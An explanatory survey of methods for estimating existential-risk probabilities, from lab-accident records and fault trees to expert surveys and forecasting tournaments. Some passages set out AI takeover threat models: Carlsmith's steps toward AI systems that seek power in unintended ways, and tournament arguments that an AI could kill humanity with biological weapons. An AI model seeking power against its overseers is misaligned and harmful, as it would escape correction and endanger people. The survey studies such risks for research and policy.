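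Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to the use of a record with no viral infections. If n laboratory-years pass without an accident, the yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which would give about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this upper limit is 0.15%, not far below their original estimate of 0.2%. They also pointed out that accidental viral infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories commonly fail to report such accidents.

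Fouchier's multiplication has another weakness. The drugs and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would do nothing about that one, so they would reduce the overall risk only about tenfold, rather than 500-fold as on Fouchier's figures. Fouchier thought that monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but his result holds only if one is extremely unlikely.

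A figure as low as one in 33 billion years also does not account for the chance that the argument for it is mistaken. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier's adjustments are wrong and the real risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, one in 10,000 a year. That possibility alone would add a risk of one in 10 billion a year, more than three times Fouchier's upper limit.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may still be wrong for Fouchier's laboratory, because they used an average over many laboratories and he described one with unusually strict precautions. Beard and colleagues treat the two results as estimates of the same risk, which makes them seem to contradict each other slightly more than they do. Fouchier recommended restarting the research only in laboratories with comparable safety measures.

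The US government paused funding for the research in 2014 and commissioned an independent assessment from the firm Gryphon Scientific (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*). According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. This range covers the whole country, so it can't be compared directly with a figure for one laboratory, but it is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

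Small yearly risks also add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing such research on bird flu in 2017. If each had the 0.01% to 0.1% yearly risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%. With Fouchier's figures, the chance would be less than one in 200 million.

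Analysts often give each step a range, as both sides did here for the chance of spread. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends usually gives too wide a range. If three independent steps each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper limits, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. Assuming that conditions will not change can make the range too narrow. Fouchier pointed out that safety standards improve, while the policy researcher David Manheim argued that travel, crowded cities and factory farms may make natural pandemics more dangerous than they were in the past.

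### Observation selection

Some events are missing from the record because nobody would have survived to write it. Imagine 1,000 planets with early life, and suppose that giant asteroids wipe out life on 900 of them. Scientists eventually appear on the other 100. None of these scientists finds evidence of a past impact that ended all life on their planet, so they might conclude that such impacts never happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

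The problem is most serious for events that would certainly have destroyed us. Some people worried, for example, that a particle collider might start a reaction that destroyed the Earth. *Extinction of the human species* reports published estimates of this risk for one American collider, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million. Cosmic rays have long caused collisions at much higher energies without disaster, but this is only partly reassuring, because even if such collisions often destroyed planets, we would still find ourselves on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom adjusted their estimate for this effect, but most researchers in the survey did not adjust for observation selection.

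The bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from 200,000 years of human survival is open to the same objection, because only a species that had survived long enough could do the calculation. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If t is the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the yearly risk is likely to be below one in 870,000.

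Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. In their simplest model, a species has the same chance of doing so each year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, but species usually go extinct after 1,000. Very few species would ever develop science, and nearly all of those that did would have done so after only about 1,000 years. Our own history is much longer than that, so we probably do not live in a world with such a high extinction rate. Under this model, the correction changes the upper limit on the yearly risk by less than a factor of two.

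The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years, because every species with scientists would then have a long history, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed timetable implausible because chance affects both biological and cultural change. That is a persuasive objection to a strictly fixed timetable, but they also found that the bias becomes severe if early science is possible but extremely unlikely, for example because it needs many separate steps. This is harder to rule out.

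### Early humans and modern civilisation

Baum's objection to the bound is instead that 200,000 years of survival may be weak evidence about the danger to modern civilisation, even if it is strong evidence about the danger to early humans.

He estimates the yearly probability of an event that has not happened in n years as 1/(3n). For 200,000 years this is about one in 600,000. For the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to his 2022 article, it is about 0.4%. This formula gives a best guess, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's 3/n gives an upper limit nine times as high, or almost 4% a year for the nuclear period.

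Baum then points out that many natural hazards do damage through things early humans did not have. A solar storm like the Carrington event would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but today it could damage power grids and satellites. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar in preparation for an attack.

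Pandemics are another example. A deadly virus in prehistory might have killed one isolated group and disappeared without leaving any archaeological trace. Air travel could now carry the same virus around the world. Humanity's survival through prehistory is therefore compatible with a much higher risk from pandemics today.

The objection is even stronger for collapse than for extinction. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old. Even if the danger had been constant and no worldwide collapse had occurred in that time, the 3/n rule would only put the risk below 0.03% a year, or about 3% a century. Today's global economy is far younger, so the upper limit based on its record is much higher.

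Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had limited their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen since prehistory, and had mentioned natural diseases spread by modern technology as a borderline case. Baum's criticism is therefore strongest against people who use the bound to dismiss natural hazards altogether. The bound still seems useful for exploding stars, whose effects on Earth depend little on how people live. More generally, modern society has advantages as well as weaknesses in avoiding extinction, since humans are now far more numerous and widespread than their ancestors were.

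### Near misses

Analysts can get more information from a short record by including events that nearly happened. The risk modeller Gordon Woo calls this counterfactual analysis. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a certain size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth in any year. An analyst who counted only impacts would have a 67% chance of recording none in a century.

Asteroids that pass close to the Earth can help us estimate how often one hits it. Suppose astronomers see 40 of this size pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre in a century. A circle of that radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's cross-section, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 100 asteroids that enter it should hit the Earth. The expected rate is then 0.4 impacts a century, or a probability of about 0.4% a year.

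Researchers can calculate from geometry how likely an asteroid's near miss was to be a hit, but they have to use judgment to estimate how likely an incident was to lead to war. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor explosion prompted some kind of military reaction, about one every four years. The yearly risk of nuclear war from such incidents is 0.025% if one in 1,000 would lead to it, and 1,000 times lower if one in a million would.

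People can also take a near miss, such as a false alarm that ends safely, as evidence either that war nearly began or that the safeguards work. An analyst has to find out whether a reliable check stopped the error or somebody happened to make a good decision. Hellman openly selected evidence about past crises so as not to seem "alarmist", which may have made his estimate easier to accept but probably also made it too low.

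### Fault trees

A fault tree can show many routes to disaster, whereas a single chain shows only one. Safety engineers developed fault trees to study how systems fail. The analyst writes the failure at the top, lists the events that could cause it below, and then lists the causes of each of those events. An "and" gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, while an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough.

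Suppose a hospital loses power only if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail. The mains fail in 10% of years and the generator in 5%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or once in 200 years.

But the storm that cuts off the mains might also flood the basement where the generator is. If the generator's chance of failure rises to 0.5 in years when the mains fail, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. That is once in 20 years, ten times as often as before. An analyst can add the flood to the tree as a common cause, but only if they think of it.

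Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to analyse inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country attacks because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. For a false alarm to cause such a war, leaders must believe it and decide to launch. Baum and other colleagues later extended the tree to all the important ways a nuclear war could start, but they did not calculate an overall probability, as Beard and colleagues note.

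Dependence matters as much here as in the hospital case. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches national leaders once a year, and the chance that they launch in response is one in 100,000 in calm periods but one in 100 in a crisis. If the two countries are in crisis 2% of the time, the average risk is about 0.02% a year, and roughly 95% of it comes from alarms during crises. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average taken from calm periods could be badly misleading. A crisis might also make false alarms more common, which would raise the risk further.

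A fault tree can be useful even without good numbers, because it shows where somebody could prevent the failure. Moving the generator upstairs would protect it from floods, and a policy of waiting for a second, independent warning would add another condition before a launch. The main danger is that an analyst leaves out a possible cause, which makes the estimated probability of failure too low, however carefully they estimate everything else.

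### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence between events as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. In the hospital example, the generator's table would give a 50% chance of failure in years when the mains fail and 5% in other years. The generator's overall chance of failing in a given year is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

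Analysts can also reason backwards from evidence. If an engineer learns that the generator failed last year, the chance that the mains failed too rises from 10% to about 53% (0.05 divided by 0.095). Analysts can use near misses and new research to revise the whole network in the same way. Beard and colleagues report that any fault tree can be turned into a Bayesian network, so switching takes time but loses nothing from the tree.

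Building a Bayesian network can take a lot of time. An event with three possible causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, needs eight probabilities, and an event with ten causes needs 1,024. Data are unlikely to exist for most of the combinations, so experts would have to estimate many of the probabilities, and when there is little evidence, those estimates would largely determine the result. Researchers had used Bayesian networks for catastrophes such as floods in China, but when Beard and colleagues wrote the survey, nobody had applied one directly to existential risk.

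### Adapting large models

Scientists in other fields have built detailed models of the climate, epidemics and the orbits of asteroids. A researcher can change the inputs of one of these models to represent a more extreme case and see how often the result is catastrophic. Risk modellers used an epidemic model to estimate the effects of a modern version of the 1918 influenza, and climate scientists adapted the models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to estimate the chance of catastrophic warming.

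Estimating the probability of an extreme event from ordinary ones works best when both follow the same rules. A large asteroid follows the same laws of motion as a small one, and astronomers can calculate its path. They have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Ord puts the chance that one of this size will hit the Earth in the coming century at about one in 120,000.

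Climate models are less reliable for extreme warming because scientists test them mainly against observed conditions, which give little information about a much hotter world. One important measure is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC puts its likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

Suppose "likely" means a 68% chance that climate sensitivity falls within the range, with the remaining 32% split equally above and below it. A symmetrical bell curve that fits this range gives about a 0.012% chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, fits the same range and gives about 0.32%, more than 25 times as high. Both curves give the same probability that sensitivity is within the likely range, so the evidence for that range does not help an analyst choose between them.

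A model may also leave out something that matters only in extreme conditions. *Extinction of the human species* describes a study in which low clouds broke up once carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. The researchers stressed how uncertain this result was. When a model produces an extreme result, its users may therefore disagree about whether they have found a real danger or a fault in the model. Some writers "correct" official projections upwards because they believe a particular input is wrong. Beard and colleagues are wary of such corrections from people who lack the expertise to rebuild the model.

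Researchers using detailed models can also reach different results because they disagree about an early step, as Lipsitch and Fouchier did. Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled a war between India and Pakistan, found that less soot would form and spread, and so expected milder effects on the climate. The two groups disagree about how cities burn, so better crop models would not settle the matter.

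### Where the estimates now stand

The estimated probability of extinction is fairly low for the natural hazards with the best records. The figures below come from *Extinction of the human species* and Baum.

| Event | Estimated frequency or probability | Main uncertainty about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Impact by an asteroid over 1 km across | 1 in 120,000 in the coming century | Whether a given impact would end civilisation or humanity |
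| Eruption on the scale of Toba | Once every 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction |
| Huge lava floods lasting many thousands of years | Once every 20 to 30 million years | How well people could adapt |
| Exploding star or gamma-ray burst near Earth | Once every 250 to 500 million years | How much of the ozone layer would be lost |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | Once every 100 to 500 years | Effects on power grids and everything that depends on them |
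| Pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of people | 1.6% a year | How much rarer a far deadlier one would be |

There is much less evidence about the hazards that researchers consider most likely to cause extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord estimated a one in 30 chance that such a pathogen would cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century. There is no record of comparable events that could show which view is closer to the truth, and any model would depend on someone's judgment of how many people might build such a weapon, whether they would use it, and how well the rest of the world would respond.

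## Estimates from expert and public judgement

When researchers cannot determine from records or models how likely a catastrophe is, they rely on opinion. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues surveyed, 45% did so at least partly, including all those on artificial intelligence. The other five methods in the survey are ways of collecting opinions. A researcher can use one person's judgement, average many people's, give some people more weight than others, organise how a group deliberates, or let people bet.

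### One person's judgement

The simplest estimate is a number with little or no reasoning attached. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that our civilisation's odds of surviving the century were "no better than fifty-fifty". Aird's (2020) database of published estimates lists the philosopher William MacAskill's figure of 1% for existential risk in the same century. Aird also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said that his own figures were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

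Figures quoted without context can also be taken to mean something nobody intended. Beard and colleagues count Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change among the opinions on human extinction. Stern needed a figure to decide how much to discount benefits in the distant future, and Aird leaves it out of his database because Stern did not mean it as an estimate.

A judgement is more useful when the assessor gives a separate estimate for each hazard and adds them up. Suppose an assessor gives 0.1% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered pandemics and 2% for everything else, a total of 3.1%. A reader who thinks the pandemic figure is ten times too high can replace it with 0.1% and get 2.2%, without having to guess what the assessor thought about nuclear war.

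An assessor can also break a single hazard into steps. Joe Carlsmith did this for artificial intelligence. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
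- It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The product of these four probabilities is about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 5%, because even very costly damage need not be permanent. Critics can see which step they disagree with, but the product is sensitive to the probability given to each one. Halving all four would give less than 1%, and setting each at 90% would give 66%. Some forecasters also suspect that people who face a long chain of questions drift towards moderate probabilities at every step, which would make the product small.

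### Evidential reasoning and calibration

Tonn and Stiefel recommended evidential reasoning, in which the assessor states what each piece of evidence contributes and leaves out their prior belief. In the survey's example, evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change suggests a 30% probability that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it will not. The other 60% is uncommitted, because the evidence does not support assigning it to either outcome.

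A combination rule, such as Dempster's rule, then merges several such judgements. Suppose that a second piece of evidence, about new weapons, gives 20% to survival and 40% to extinction, and leaves 40% uncommitted. Under Dempster's rule, the assessor multiplies each share from the first piece of evidence by each share from the second. The contradictory pairs, survival with extinction, total 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.14. The assessor discards these and scales the remaining 0.86 up to 100%. The result is 35% for survival, 37% for extinction and 28% uncommitted, so the probability of extinction is between 37% and 65%.

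A range that wide shows how little the evidence constrains the probability, which a single figure would not show. But someone still has to choose the 30% and the 10%, and the rule assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

Tonn and Stiefel describe another technique that starts from the outcome. The assessor imagines ways humanity could die out until few others seem to be left, then judges what share of all possible futures end in these ways. Beard and colleagues complain that nobody in the field had used any of these techniques well, although the techniques involve little more than writing down one's reasoning.

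They make a similar complaint about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably in a few hours with free tools. Yet few of the researchers who published subjective estimates mentioned such training or stated how uncertain they were. These researchers tended to give a precise number surrounded by vague language.

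Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a training game that the grant-making organisation commissioned for its staff and later released to the public. It also cites a study by Chang and colleagues (2016), in which one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts.

Calibration training takes little effort and is worth doing, but it may not help much with estimating the risk of extinction. People practise on questions with known answers and ordinary probabilities. To check whether someone's "one in 10,000" is accurate, a trainer would need tens of thousands of questions at that level. A person could therefore be perfectly calibrated between 5% and 95% and still misjudge the probability of extinction by a factor of 100.

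### When averaging helps

Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual mistakes. Part of each person's error is their own, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, and part is a bias, b, that everyone shares. If the individual errors are independent, the average of n people's estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Suppose visitors guess the height of a tower. Each is typically off by 10 metres in one direction or the other, and fog adds another 5 metres to every guess. Averaging 100 guesses shrinks the individual errors to about 1 metre, but the average is still about 5 metres too high, and would stay so with another 10,000 guesses.

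On yes-or-no questions, a larger group can even do worse than a smaller one. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 40%, perhaps because they have all read the same misleading article.

People who estimate existential risk could easily share a bias. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length. Researchers often hand out their surveys at conferences, where people discuss the questions between sessions. Worried people may also be more likely to reply, which matters when response rates are low. In one 2022 survey of AI researchers, only about 17% of those invited replied.

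At a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. The medians for particular causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who reported the results, advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt".

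In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform humans would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. This is the same figure as in 2008, but the later question had no deadline and covered more than extinction. Beard and colleagues praise the 2017 survey for its care with statistics and uncertainty, but small changes in its wording produced inconsistent answers about when such machines would arrive.

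The combined estimate also depends on which average is used. If three people estimate a risk at 0.01%, 1% and 20%, the median is 1%, the ordinary mean is 7%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is about 0.6%. In July 2019, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for human extinction by 2100. Jhrosenberg reports that a colleague who had estimated the risk of nuclear war accepted that he should have used a geometric mean for one of his inputs, which would lower his figure a little. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticises the disagreement among existing aggregates of existential risk forecasts, some of which differ more than tenfold.

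Most surveys report the median, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Alexey Turchin argues that the median can be the wrong choice for safety. If experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, people preparing for it should pay more attention to the earliest plausible date than to the median date.

### Why medians do not combine

Medians cause a further problem when a survey asks about a risk in stages. Suppose three experts each estimate the probability that somebody will build superintelligent AI this century, and the probability that it will cause human extinction if built.

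| Expert | Built this century | Extinction if built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The experts' own answers imply probabilities of extinction from this cause of 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. An analyst who multiplied the two medians would report 25%, nearly three times as high, because the experts who think superintelligence is likely are also the ones who think it is safe.

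Ordinary means do not multiply correctly either. Here the two means multiply to about 0.24, while the mean of the products is about 0.12. Multiplying each expert's answers before combining the results avoids this problem, but it is possible only if the survey's organisers keep each person's answers together and publish them.

In the 2008 survey, the medians for seven separate causes of extinction sum to 13.6%, well below the 19% median for extinction overall. Participants may have been thinking of causes the survey didn't ask about, or the gap may arise partly because the medians of separate estimates need not sum to the median of their total. We can't tell which from the published medians alone.

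### Giving some people more weight

An analyst can give more weight to the answers of experts who are better judges. Roger Cooke's "classical" method tests experts with questions whose answers the analyst knows or can soon find out. For each question, experts might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. An expert whose ranges contain the answer nine times out of ten gets more influence over the final estimate than one whose ranges contain it four times out of ten. Beard and colleagues cite several studies in which this method did better than simple averaging.

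Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, which is a weakness of using expert judgement to estimate its probability. An analyst could test experts on their predictions of next year's progress in AI, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell whether those who do well would also be good at predicting the next century.

Two other ways of weighting experts do not require a track record. Experts can rate each other, although this may measure reputation more than accuracy. An analyst can also ask the same question twice and give more weight to experts whose answers are consistent. Bamber and Aspinall did this when they asked experts about future sea-level rise two years apart and forbade them to look at their first answers. But an expert might change their answer because they were guessing both times or because they had learned something, and the analyst cannot easily tell which.

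The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, weighted people's forecasts by how accurately they had predicted world events. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes the tournaments the project competed in, which the research arm of the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities on questions such as whether a ruler would lose power, and updated them until the answer was known.

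The project scored each forecast with a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower scores are better. The project called its best performers superforecasters, and they did better than subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research finding that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so the superforecasters' success was not just luck.

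*Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts across 200 questions. But superforecasters did much worse on questions about events more than a year away, and most questions about existential risk concern much longer periods.

Scoring rules also can't show which forecasters judge extinction risk better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.001% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 5%. If humanity survives, the first gets the better score, whether the real risk was one in a million or one in ten. The second would get the better score only if humanity went extinct, and then nobody would be left to calculate it. Choosing forecasters by their scores on these questions would therefore mean choosing those who gave the lowest probabilities.

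### Structured deliberation

Organisers can also try to improve people's judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone with an extreme answer must justify it, and everyone may then revise their answers. Researchers have used Delphi for numerical estimates in many areas of risk analysis, but when Beard and colleagues wrote, existential risk researchers had used it only qualitatively, to identify emerging issues.

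In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), participants look into the question and argue with each other directly instead of reading a summary. They then submit their final estimates anonymously, and the organiser combines these without seeking consensus.

Both procedures make experts explain their judgements, and anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds without embarrassment. But neither procedure removes the bias introduced by the choice of experts. A stubborn participant can pull the others towards their view, some may give way to avoid conflict, and discussion sometimes polarises the group.

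The Good Judgment Project put some forecasters in teams, trained them and tracked their results. Team members shared information and had to defend their probabilities. This improved accuracy even among people who had not started out as gifted forecasters. But the project took four years to assemble its elite team, and few research groups could spend that long. No superforecasters had estimated the chance of human extinction by the time of the survey, although Open Philanthropy had commissioned a team to forecast nuclear war.

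Experts sometimes refuse to give a number. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Many had little practice with probabilities and denied that such a disease could occur. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic and challenged them to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties such a disease would need.

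After this, the experts gave estimates that agreed reasonably well. Only one still called the event impossible, and now gave the reason that public health services would always stop the disease in time. None of them would let Manheim quote them, because they thought even discussing such an event could harm their reputations.

Manheim got more information than a questionnaire would have. But an interviewer who argues against "impossible" and accepts "1%" unchallenged can push estimates upward. An equally persistent interviewer could ask people who gave high estimates why no previous disease had killed so many.

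### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 30p, the price implies roughly a 30% chance of the event. Someone who thinks the true chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Beard and colleagues note that markets have done well even on very uncertain questions, such as whether physicists at CERN would find the Higgs boson.

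Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that prediction market prices are fairly accurate for events that will be decided soon but significantly biased for distant ones. Part of the reason may be that traders have to wait for their money. At 3% interest, £1 paid in 2100 is worth about 11p today. Traders who know little may also assume that the current price is right and leave it alone.

Prediction markets cannot estimate the probability of extinction. A contract that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to a buyer who is certain that it will, because the buyer will be dead. A contract that pays £1 if humanity survives pays out in every case where the holder, or the holder's heirs, could spend the money. A sensible trader would therefore value it the same whether the risk was 1% or 50%, so its price would contain no information about the risk.

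Metaculus has hosted a question on human extinction anyway, and asks users to answer it "in good faith". The survey classes the site as a prediction market, but its users mostly submit probabilities and earn points instead of trading for money. One proposal is to trade something that would be valuable after a disaster, such as a place in a shelter, since people would pay more for it if they thought a disaster was likely. This might work for catastrophes that some people survive.

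Another proposal is to bet on related events that would leave survivors to collect their winnings, such as a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon. Such a market could help to estimate the chance of that event, but someone would still have to judge how likely the event was to lead to extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accepted that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because results come slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. They suggested also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, which organisers can check immediately.

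The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the others were experts, mostly on particular hazards. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants debated 59 questions. They made forecasts alone before discussing the questions, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion.

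The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2030. For questions about later dates, it used the scoring method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed, and it gave prizes for persuasive explanations. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

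| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The gap was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice as high as AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth as high as AI. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. They were asked about pathogens in a survey after the tournament because the institute's funders worried that a public debate on the subject might spread dangerous ideas.

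Hadshar summarises the arguments about AI. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others replied that an AI could use biological weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. The groups also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter.

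Knowledge of particular hazards probably does not explain the whole gap. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some participants were generally more pessimistic than others. Selection could have contributed, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern.

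Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates themselves. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all experts on AI. The superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members talk to each other a lot. Their scores don't show whether those forecasts are accurate.

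After the tournament, the institute asked people to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without it, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%. If both figures were one consistent person's answers, it would be reasonable to infer that this person gave such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%), but the same inference about the group does not follow from two medians.

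The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the hazards, both gave the largest share to AI.

### Whether debate narrowed the gap

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though the organisers had paid people to be persuasive.

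Participants who commented on the institute's announcement offered some practical reasons. They had argued in written comments, often with anonymous strangers. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had also spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Another participant wanted calls where people could examine their disagreements properly. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

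The institute's follow-up gave people a better chance to do that, bringing together 22 participants chosen because they disagreed about AI. It used the definition of existential catastrophe that includes a collapse lasting a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Because participants were selected for their disagreement, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. But it shows that informed people can discuss the same question under an agreed definition and remain more than a hundredfold apart.

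Neither the mean nor the median would summarise the two groups' estimates well. The mean would be about 10%, which neither group believes, and the median would depend mostly on how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

### What short-term accuracy revealed

The institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in 2025, after 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

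Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

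Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of their forecasts also helped, as expected if many of their errors were independent. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules. The first rule would also correctly predict human survival every year until extinction, so this kind of success is little evidence about extinction.

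The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute therefore could not use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, as it had hoped to do. Forecasting skill may not carry over to the distant future, or 38 questions may be too few to separate people who performed so similarly.

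The experts were less surprised by how fast AI advanced, which is some evidence against sceptics who relied on slow progress. It is weak evidence about extinction, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that humans will keep control or that some would survive. In the original tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the answers to those questions could give little evidence of which side was right about 2100. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

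### Percentages and odds

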